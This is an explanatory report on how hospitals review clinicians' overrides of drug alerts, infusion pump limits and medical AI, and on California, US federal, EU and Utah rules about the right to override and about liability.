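The allergy cases were the most useful for finding errors to correct. One patient's record listed an allergy to heparin in a salt solution, and the software warned about a different drug in salt solution. Another patient's record listed a seafood allergy as an iodine allergy, which set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected only one of the allergy entries while the patients were in intensive care, so the next doctor to order the same drugs would probably see the same false alarm.

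#### Angry comments

Typed comments can reveal more than menu choices, though many comments are useless. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) studied alerts at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. Of the group's 282 active alert rules, 120 had at least ten comments. They read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

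They found 62 broken rules and another 13 that they could improve. One rule triggered a warning about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, because the software treated the word as a missing or low result. Fixing this cut the alert from 977 firings a week to 474. Another rule triggered a recommendation to prescribe a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, which the drug database listed in a separate class. The software team had already fixed that rule by the time of the investigation. A third rule prompted doctors to order blood tests for patients who used ciclosporin only as eye drops.

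A rule counted as "broken" if it fired even once in a way that contradicted its stated logic, so some of the 62 rules may have worked properly nearly all the time. Still, the hospital group had not known about many real faults that its doctors were describing every day.

The researchers also tested ways to choose which rules to investigate first. Of 20 rules picked at random, about 12 would have a fault. Of the 20 with the highest rate of comments, only eight did. Searching the comments for words and punctuation that suggested annoyance found 16 faulty rules, and a statistical classifier trained on sample comments found 17. The content of the comments was therefore much more informative than their frequency. Partners began emailing each day's comments to the software team with the angry ones highlighted. Language models can now do some of the reading, and *Why do users override alerts?* describes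 using one to summarise comments.

#### Alerts that never appear

Override records don't show when an alert fails to fire, because nobody can override or complain about an alert that never appears. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that such failures are particularly hard to detect and that malfunctions often last a long time. Common causes include software upgrades, changes to the codes for drugs or tests, and staff who disable a rule by accident.

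A sudden drop in how often an alert fires can reveal that its rule has stopped working. A rule that never worked won't show such a drop, so a hospital can also create fictional patients who should trigger each important alert and regularly check that they do.

### From override records to a better rule

Suppose a hospital reviews an alert that prompts doctors to order a blood test for patients taking a certain drug. The alert fired 1,000 times last year. Doctors accepted it 50 times and overrode it 950 times.

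The hospital draws a random sample of the overrides, and two reviewers judge each one by written criteria. They find that 90% were right. If the sample is typical, about 855 of the 950 overrides were right and 95 were wrong. The 95 wrongly overridden alerts were valid, and if all 50 accepted alerts were valid too, 145 of the 1,000 alerts were valid, or 14.5%. With a sample of 100 overrides, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 21%. Reviewers should also check some of the accepted alerts, because doctors may have ordered unnecessary tests.

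Next, the reviewers look for a cause that the needless alerts share. They discover that 600 were for patients who used the drug only as eye drops. If the rule excludes those patients, 400 firings remain, and 145 of them are valid:

145 ÷ 400 = about 36%

The share of valid alerts has more than doubled without losing any useful warnings. A cruder change could appear almost as successful while doing harm. Suppose the new rule ignores everyone with a prescription for the drops, including 20 patients in the valid group who also take the tablets. The alert then fires 380 times and is valid 125 times, or 33%, but those 20 patients no longer trigger a warning even though they need the test.

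Under the old rule, doctors accepted 50 of the 145 valid alerts, or 34%. The clumsy rule would produce only 125 valid alerts, so doctors would have to accept 40% of them to order as many useful tests. They might do so if fewer false alarms led them to trust the alert more, but the hospital would have to measure this. Checking for tablets as well as drops would avoid the problem.

Before release, the software team should test the new rule on fictional patients, including one who uses only drops and one who uses both forms. After release, the old rule can keep running silently so that reviewers can find the patients who no longer trigger an alert and check whether any were harmed. A short period without harm is weak evidence of safety, because even if none of 600 patients is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200.

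#### Finding the cause outside the software

A few alerts often produce most of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

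Eight of the eleven alerts had been troublesome at a steady rate. An expert panel linked four of these to regulatory requirements, such as documenting blood transfusions, so the hospital could not simply turn them off. Others fired at the wrong point in the work, such as one that prompted physicians to verify a patient's medicines when they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

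Another alert, warning that a patient was not under the right infection precautions, surged in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. The surge came around when the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19 and adopted new precautions, changes that a review of the code alone would not have revealed.

### Vanderbilt's alert clean-up

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville turned this kind of review into a competition called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital had 419 alerts, which fired about 488,000 times a week. Users accepted 1.5% of all firings and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work.

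In two three-month rounds in 2020, 24 doctors, nurses and other staff each chose one or more alerts to review. They studied each alert's logic and history, cases where colleagues had rejected it, and the medical evidence. They then discussed possible changes with the people affected, tested any new version, and monitored it after release. Participants earned more points for burdensome and complicated alerts, and the winners received a golden mouse trophy.

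They reviewed 84 alerts, changed 42, turned off ten and left 32 as they were. This removed about 71,000 firings a week, roughly 15%, after adjustment for trends in unmodified alerts. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for about 41,000 of those, and without it the reduction would have been about 6%.

The programme took fairly little time. Its leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and participants spent from two hours to 20 or more. It also produced some good designs. One participant replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading, which kept the information without the interruption.

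The published results do not show whether patients benefited. McCoy and colleagues counted how often alerts fired, but did not report whether removing an alert harmed any patient. Only about 9% of the hospital's alert firings had interrupted anyone, so staff may have saved less time than the total suggests.

### Dose limits in infusion pumps

Hospitals have applied the same method to "smart" infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. The nurse selects a drug and programs a dose, and the pump compares it with limits in the hospital's drug library. The nurse can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the nurse must either reprogram the pump or bypass all the limits by running it outside the library.

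Records of the doses that nurses tried to program can show where a limit is wrong. Suppose the soft limit for a drug is 10 units an hour, but doctors often order 12, and nurses override the alert every time. Raising the limit to 15 would remove those alerts and still catch a mistaken entry of 100 instead of 10. It would no longer catch an entry of 14 instead of 10, so a pharmacist has to decide how dangerous that smaller error would be.

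Such revisions have reduced the number of alerts. IVTeam's *How to manage smart infusion pump drug libraries* describes pharmacists, nurses and engineers from several health systems who agreed on a common process for reviewing alerts and limits. Alerts per pump fell by half over four years. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a hospital where departments outside intensive care bypassed the library 34% of the time, partly because some limits were too strict. The hospital then revised the library.

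A drop in alerts is weak evidence of safety, since any hospital can achieve it by loosening its dose limits. Greater use of the drug library is stronger evidence, because pumps don't check doses when staff bypass it. Hughes, Cole and Tims (2024), in *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps*, studied a children's hospital where staff had used the library for only 46% of infusions. They found that updating the library increased its use and reduced alerts more than any other measure.

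Hospitals can also test limits before nurses rely on them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a neonatal unit that searched 601 reports of medication errors and found 21 involving a wrong infusion rate. The researchers turned these mistakes into test cases, such as rates two, five and ten times too high, and programmed them into pumps for imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. Such tests check the new limits against errors staff have made, which a log of overrides cannot do by itself.

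### Why frequent overrides do not justify a change

The pump data also show why a hospital should not remove an alert just because staff nearly always override it. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could pass, but they changed the settings in response to the other 3.6%, about 136,000 times. Hard limits, which nurses cannot override, led to another 290,000 changes.

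Nobody knows how many of these changes prevented harm, because the data did not include patients' drugs or outcomes. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. But *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports some clearly dangerous errors. Nurses overrode 79% of soft alerts for high doses, yet they reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after seeing one. Hard limits blocked another 160 attempts, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose.

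Most of the overrides may also be wrong, as they were for the most severe drug interaction alerts in Boston. Loosening the rule would then make things worse, so the hospital should consider clearer wording, training or a hard stop instead. At Vanderbilt, participants chose alerts from a list ranked partly by how often users overrode them, and still decided that 32 of the 84 needed no change.

Override counts help hospitals decide which alerts to review first. An alert that fires often and has many overrides wastes the most staff time if it is faulty.

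### Training clinical AI on overrides

In the methods described so far, people read the records and rewrite the rules. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using overrides to train the AI that makes the recommendations. The proposal is modeled on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's possible answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. A doctor who rejects a recommended drug and prescribes another has made a similar comparison, for a real patient whose outcome the system can later record.

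The proposal sorts overrides into five types, each with a different consequence for the software:

| Why the clinician overrode the AI | What the developers should do |
|---|---|
| Knew something about the patient that the AI did not | Give the AI that kind of information |
| Had the same information but judged it differently | Change how the AI values the two treatments |
| Agreed, but lacked time, staff or tools | Leave the override out of the training data |
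| Had to follow a local protocol | Teach the AI the protocol |
| Lacked the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation | Leave the recommendation alone and support the clinician |

The last type is Singh and colleagues' most original contribution. They imagine an AI that correctly recommends a heart failure drug to 50 primary care doctors, 35 of whom reject the advice because they are unsure how to start the drug. A system that learned from the majority would stop recommending it, an effect they call "suppression bias".

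To prevent it, they give each clinician a capability score for each area of medicine. The AI also estimates a value, R, for each possible treatment. The probability that a clinician prefers their own choice to the AI's is then:

Probability = σ(β × [R(clinician's choice) − R(AI's recommendation)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and β rises with the clinician's capability. If the clinician's choice really is better by one unit, an expert with a β of 2 would prefer it 88% of the time, while a novice with a β of 0.2 would prefer it 55% of the time. The system therefore learns much more from the expert's override. It alternates between estimating the values of the treatments and the clinicians' capabilities, using each to improve the other.

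The main objection is that overrides reflect clinicians' errors, habits and workload as well as their knowledge. In the invented review of the blood test alert, doctors overrode 95 of the 145 valid alerts. An AI that copied the majority would learn to withhold the warning for patients who needed it. Singh and colleagues recognise this danger and try to address it by sorting overrides into five types. But clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so the system has to infer the type from patterns of behaviour. The reasons clinicians pick from a menu would be a poor substitute, because they choose them carelessly.

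The capability score could also become circular. If the system rates clinicians partly by how often they agree with it, it will give less weight to the clinicians best placed to correct it. Patient outcomes provide an independent check but can also mislead, because doctors may override the AI more often for their sickest patients, who would do worse under either treatment.

Another problem is that R depends on how the insurer pays for care. Singh and colleagues include payment because it affects what clinicians choose, and they argue that such training is safe only where payment rewards good long-term results. Their company, Altitude, developed the method under such contracts. Payment can help explain why a doctor overrode a recommendation, but it should not change which treatment the AI rates as best, because a patient's medical needs are the same under any contract.

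The idea is still promising, especially for finding information that the AI lacks, but Singh and colleagues have not yet reported whether it works in practice. A safer approach would train the AI on only those overrides that independent reviewers had judged right, plus some accepted recommendations that they had judged wrong. Before releasing each new version of the AI, developers should test it on cases where clinicians rejected good advice, to make sure it still gives that advice.

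## Laws on the right to override medical AI

Doctors and nurses are usually formally allowed to reject an AI system's advice, but some say their employers press them to follow it. In 2026 California's legislature passed two bills meant to protect clinicians' judgment, and the governor signed one. A bill in the US Senate would go further, and the European Union has written human oversight into its law on AI.

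### Pressure to comply

*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Associated Press, 2025) describes an incident at a Dignity Health hospital in Nevada. Software flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. The nurse, Adam Hart, found that the patient was on dialysis, which makes a large dose dangerous because failing kidneys can't remove the excess. His supervisor told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slower infusion only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

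The Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) reports a similar complaint from Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse and union representative at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert indicated that her patient had sepsis, and she was sure it was wrong. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and the alert proved wrong.

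Hart had a stronger case for an override than Beebe. He knew a broken-leg fact that anyone could check, and following the alert could have seriously harmed the patient. Beebe's protocol required a blood test, which carried a small risk of infection, while ignoring a correct sepsis alert can be fatal. A hospital can reasonably require the test even when an experienced nurse is fairly sure that the patient doesn't have sepsis. Threatening to discipline nurses who object is harder to defend, because it also discourages objections like Hart's.

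The Journal also cites a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override it, 31% that they could not, and 34% that they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union was campaigning on the issue and may have reached nurses who already had complaints, so the survey does not reliably show how common the problem is.

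In *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), the California Hospital Association replies that clinicians already have full authority over care decisions and that AI only informs their judgment. That may describe most hospitals' written policies, but Hart's supervisor could overrule him without changing any policy.

The clearest example of pressure to follow software comes from insurance. NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used software to predict how long each patient would need in a rehabilitation facility. Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news site STAT that managers told staff to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. UnitedHealth replied that the software was a guide and that its coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria. That may be true, but a target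 that tight leaves staff little room to act on what they learn about a patient.

Liz Ortega, the California legislator who wrote one of the two bills, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that health workers face a "double bind" in which they get the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it.

### Three texts compared

The table compares the two California bills with the federal one, S. 2997. ("AB" stands for Assembly Bill.)

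| | AB 1979 | AB 2575 | S. 2997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law from 1 January 2027 | Vetoed | In committee |
| Software covered | AI that aids clinical decisions | The same | AI and other software that applies algorithms or clinical guidelines |
| Main duty of employers | Take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgment | Not to retaliate | Adopt an override policy, train staff and set up a joint committee |
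| Ban on punishing an override | No | Yes, if the override was the sole reason | Yes |
| Enforcement | Mainly licensing boards | California's Labor Commissioner | Federal health and labor departments, and lawsuits by staff |

#### AB 1979: the ability to judge

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. When AI informs a patient's care, the statute requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed clinician can still exercise independent professional judgment (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). It also bars them from using AI to perform, on its own, any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

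An earlier version, from April, was stricter. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), it required organisations to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output and that a professional actually exercised independent judgment before approving a decision based on it. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) objected on behalf of the hospital association that this made hospitals responsible for something only the individual clinician could do. The 2 July version, which the Board analysed in August, had the softer wording that became law.

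The hospitals' argument was reasonable, since an employer can't tell whether a doctor who agrees with the AI has thought about it. But the change means the law does nothing about automation bias, because a hospital meets its duty if a doctor has the *ability* to judge, even if that doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it.

The statute does not define reasonable steps. They might include a simple way to reject an output, enough time to check it, and a senior person to call when a nurse disagrees with a protocol. Enforcement is also limited. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians, and that licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The section gives a nurse no new way to complain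 if a hospital punishes her for an override.

#### AB 2575: retaliation and blame

AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" that worker's override of, or reliance on, an AI system's output, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026). Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws. They would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written policies, but an employer could not have relied on a policy requiring staff to defer to the AI.

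The bill's other half concerned lawsuits by patients. A company that makes or deploys a faulty system can argue that a clinician's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that ends the company's responsibility. Suppose software recommends ten times the right dose and a tired doctor approves it. If a court accepted this defence, the software company would owe the patient nothing. AB 2575 would have ruled out the defence, though the company could still have argued that the doctor bore most of the fault. California already bars companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

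A coalition of hospitals, doctors' groups and technology companies opposed the bill. Its letter, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), warned that employers would be unable to correct a clinician whose override had harmed a patient. The association's chief executive wrote in *AI Issue Marks Final Push of Legislative Session* that the bill would create "a protected class" of workers. This overstated the effect of the final text, which legislators amended after the letter. The final text let the Labor Commissioner consider evidence that the employer had acted for another reason, such as the clinician's failure to meet the standard of care.

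The word "solely" made the protection rather weak. Most employers can find a second reason for their action, and an employer could defeat a complaint by showing that the override was not the only reason.

#### The veto

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he vetoed it because he thought the "solely" test was impractical and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) shows that an Assembly committee had added the "solely" test in April to address opponents' concerns.

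The second objection is stronger. The bill did not require the commissioner to decide whether the worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed that it had disciplined a nurse for a dangerous mistake, the commissioner could hardly tell whether the claim was a pretext without judging how dangerous the mistake was. A panel of clinicians could have advised on that.

Neither reason applies to the half of the bill about patients' lawsuits. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that the veto message did not discuss that half, so the governor's view of it is unknown. National Nurses United, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, called the veto a green light for hospitals to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. Unions were happier with the session as a whole. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026)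 reports that they won seven of the nine AI bills they backed.

One of the bills Newsom signed may protect some clinicians indirectly. SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on software output, according to Holland & Knight. If a hospital's software ranked a nurse as a frequent overrider, a manager would need other evidence before disciplining or dismissing the nurse. The law does not stop managers from punishing an override they witnessed.

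#### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* is the most detailed of the three. Its three Democratic sponsors include Senator Markey, who also led the inquiry into remote assistance for driverless cars. The bill would require employers to let health professionals override an output in good time whenever they judge an override appropriate for the patient. Employers would also have to train staff in how the system works, where it may fail, and when and how to override it. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including union representatives, would review every quarter how the policies were working.

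The bill also covers insurers and the staff who make coverage decisions for them, so it could apply to targets like naviHealth's. Its ban on retaliation includes bad performance reviews and worse shifts. Fines could reach $76,987 for one violation and ten times that for repeated violations, and staff could sue.

It also avoids the problem with "solely". For complaints to the Department of Labor, it uses the burden of proof from the aviation whistleblower law. The worker only has to show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

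The bill seems to forbid hard stops, which is a serious flaw. It defines clinical decision support broadly enough to include ordinary drug alerts, and it requires employers to allow any override that the clinician thinks appropriate. Reviewers in Boston rejected nearly all overrides of the most severe interaction alerts, so requiring hospitals to allow them could harm patients. A block that a pharmacist can lift quickly might still comply, but the text is unclear on this.

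LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) shows that the Senate referred the bill to its health committee on 9 October 2025, and listed no further action as of late August 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Reviewing overrides without naming the clinician

The federal bill would prohibit employers from sharing "override data" about a specific professional, or about a group small enough for someone to identify its members. It also calls for employers to review feedback about outputs that need frequent overrides. These aims conflict because a reviewer usually has to read a patient's chart to judge an override, and the chart names the clinician.

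The bill would still allow a good deal of review, and it expressly lets employers examine how well the AI performs. A hospital could count overrides for each alert across a large department, or give reviewers a random sample of cases with the clinicians' names removed. That would be enough for most of the repairs hospitals have made to their alerts, because reviewers don't need to know who overrode an alert to see that its rule confuses eye drops with tablets.

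Small workplaces would have more difficulty. If a rural clinic has two nurses on night shifts, almost any figure about those shifts identifies them. The clinic could pool its records with those of other clinics, as long as nobody could trace a case back to its source.

Reviewers would also find it harder to help a clinician who repeatedly makes the same mistake. Airlines solve this with a gatekeeper who knows the crew's identity and contacts them privately. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so a hospital could not be sure whether a similar arrangement was legal. Training an AI on overrides, as Singh and colleagues propose, would be even riskier, because their method scores each clinician's capability and the hospital might have to send the underlying data to the developer.

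The exceptions would let employers share identifiable data in legal proceedings over malpractice or negligence. A hospital's lawyers might therefore use a doctor's override history after a patient was harmed, even though a senior colleague could not have used it earlier to prevent the harm. Another exception, for confidential peer review, would fix much of this problem if it banned using the results for pay or discipline except in cases of serious danger.

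Losing individual clinicians' override *rates* would matter less. The Boston study of kidney alerts found that the most frequent overriders were right about as often as their colleagues, so ranking clinicians by override rate would have embarrassed some of them without doing much to identify poor judgment.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duty on the companies that build AI. Article 14 requires them to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes software that triages emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that need outside approval. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

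- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

A separate article requires hospitals and other users to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

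Article 14 covers more of what an override needs than the California law does. The Lion Air crew who crashed had the authority to stop MCAS but did not know it existed, so a legal right to override it would not have helped them. Article 14 would require the maker of a comparable medical system to give users the means to understand and recognise its failures.

Few laws name automation bias, as Article 14 does, but asking people to remain aware of it is probably the weakest item on the article's list. In Skitka's experiments, teaching students about the bias reduced only their commission errors. Companies could do more by testing whether typical users catch the system's errors and changing the display if they don't. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test. It also does not protect a doctor whose employer dislikes her overrides, leaving that to employment law.

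These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. Amendments agreed in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus package postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Utah's pilot: less review over time

Utah is testing a system that removes the guarantee of a human decision in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a trial that began in October, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

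In the first stage, the physician can reject a prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, the physician can only correct a mistake after the patient may have started treatment. In the third, nobody will review most prescriptions. A California clinic probably could not go beyond the first stage once AB 1979 takes effect, because prescribing requires a licence.

The approach makes sense where mistakes do little harm, and Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A doctor who approves hundreds of good prescriptions in a row may also stop reading them closely, so reviewing every prescription for a limited period could be more careful than doing so indefinitely.

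However, so few patients may not reveal a serious mistake. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 50, there would be a 13% chance that it made none with the first 100 patients. If the mistake affected one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that it affected none of the first 500. The weekly sample therefore has to continue for as long as the AI prescribes, and physicians should choose it at random. Doctors' rejections in the first stage would also be valuable evidence if the state published how many there were and whether a second doctor agreed with them.

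### Who gets the blame

Even a doctor whose employer welcomes overrides may worry about being sued. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argues that this rule makes standard treatment the legally safest choice for doctors, whatever the AI recommends. Doctors would then use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do, and patients would miss out when the AI found a better treatment.

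*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary people would judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice. In the study, 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. The AI had recommended standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they did not judge the doctor similarly more favourably for rejecting it. Juries may therefore be more open to non-standard AI advice than lawyers had assumed, and a doctor who overrides an AI to give non-standard care is in the weakest position.

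The problem is more acute for radiologists. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| Missed condition | AI also missed it | AI found it, but the radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the brain | 50% | 73% |
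| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but looked worse to jurors when the AI had been right. An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection, since the results did not differ significantly from those for a radiologist who worked without AI. Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in the brain case, probably because it reminded them that an AI that raises many false alarms will sometimes be right about a finding that a reasonable doctor would dismiss.

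Unlike real jurors, mock jurors read a short case description alone, without hearing experts or deliberating. Most claims also never reach a jury. These experiments are therefore better evidence of what doctors have reason to fear than of how courts will decide.

That fear can still change decisions. If both kinds of mistake would harm the patient equally, the threshold for an override is 50%. But if the doctor also fears being blamed for a mistaken override, and gives that as much weight as the harm to the patient, O doubles and the threshold rises to 67%. When the AI marks a scan as abnormal, the doctor is safest agreeing and ordering more tests. Patients then get unnecessary scans, biopsies or blood thinners, but they are less likely to sue over these.

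AB 2575 would have done little to protect doctors who override medical AI. It would have limited the defences of those who made or deployed the software, but this rule did not apply to malpractice suits against individual clinicians. It could still have made companies more careful, because they could no longer have escaped liability by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error. A better defence for doctors is a record, made at the time, of why they rejected the output, together with the system's known error rate for similar patients.

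### Whether a right to override improves overrides

The strongest objection to these laws is that they protect bad overrides as well as good ones. Doctors often reject valid drug alerts, and radiologists in several experiments rejected correct AI readings. In the hypothetical example of a system that errs in 5% of cases, staff who overrode it whenever they disagreed with it more than doubled the errors. A law that encouraged them to do this could harm patients even if they all acted in good faith.

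Supporters can answer that the laws protect people from punishment and do not require them to override more. They can also point out that fear of punishment discourages the nurse who has found that a patient is on dialysis at least as much as the nurse who is merely annoyed by the alert, and probably more, since conscientious people worry about breaking rules. Staff who fear punishment also have a motive to hide their overrides, for example by entering a false reason, and the hospital then can't learn from them.

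Both arguments are plausible, and there is no evidence yet to decide between them. AB 1979 has not taken effect, and the other two texts are not law. California could collect that evidence by asking a few hospitals to have independent clinicians judge samples of overrides and accepted outputs before January 2027 and again a year or two later.

In the meantime, legislators could give the most protection to the overrides most likely to be right. In the same example, staff who overrode the system only when they found a verifiable broken-leg fact would have cut the errors from 100 to 79. A law could forbid punishing a clinician who records such a fact or gets a second clinician to agree, unless the record is false. Other overrides would remain lawful but open to confidential review by colleagues. Hospitals could keep hard stops where they had evidence that overrides were nearly always wrong,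 as long as someone with authority to lift them was on call. Hart would have been fully protected once he recorded that his patient was on dialysis. Beebe, who was relying only on her experience, would have needed a colleague's agreement or a blood test.
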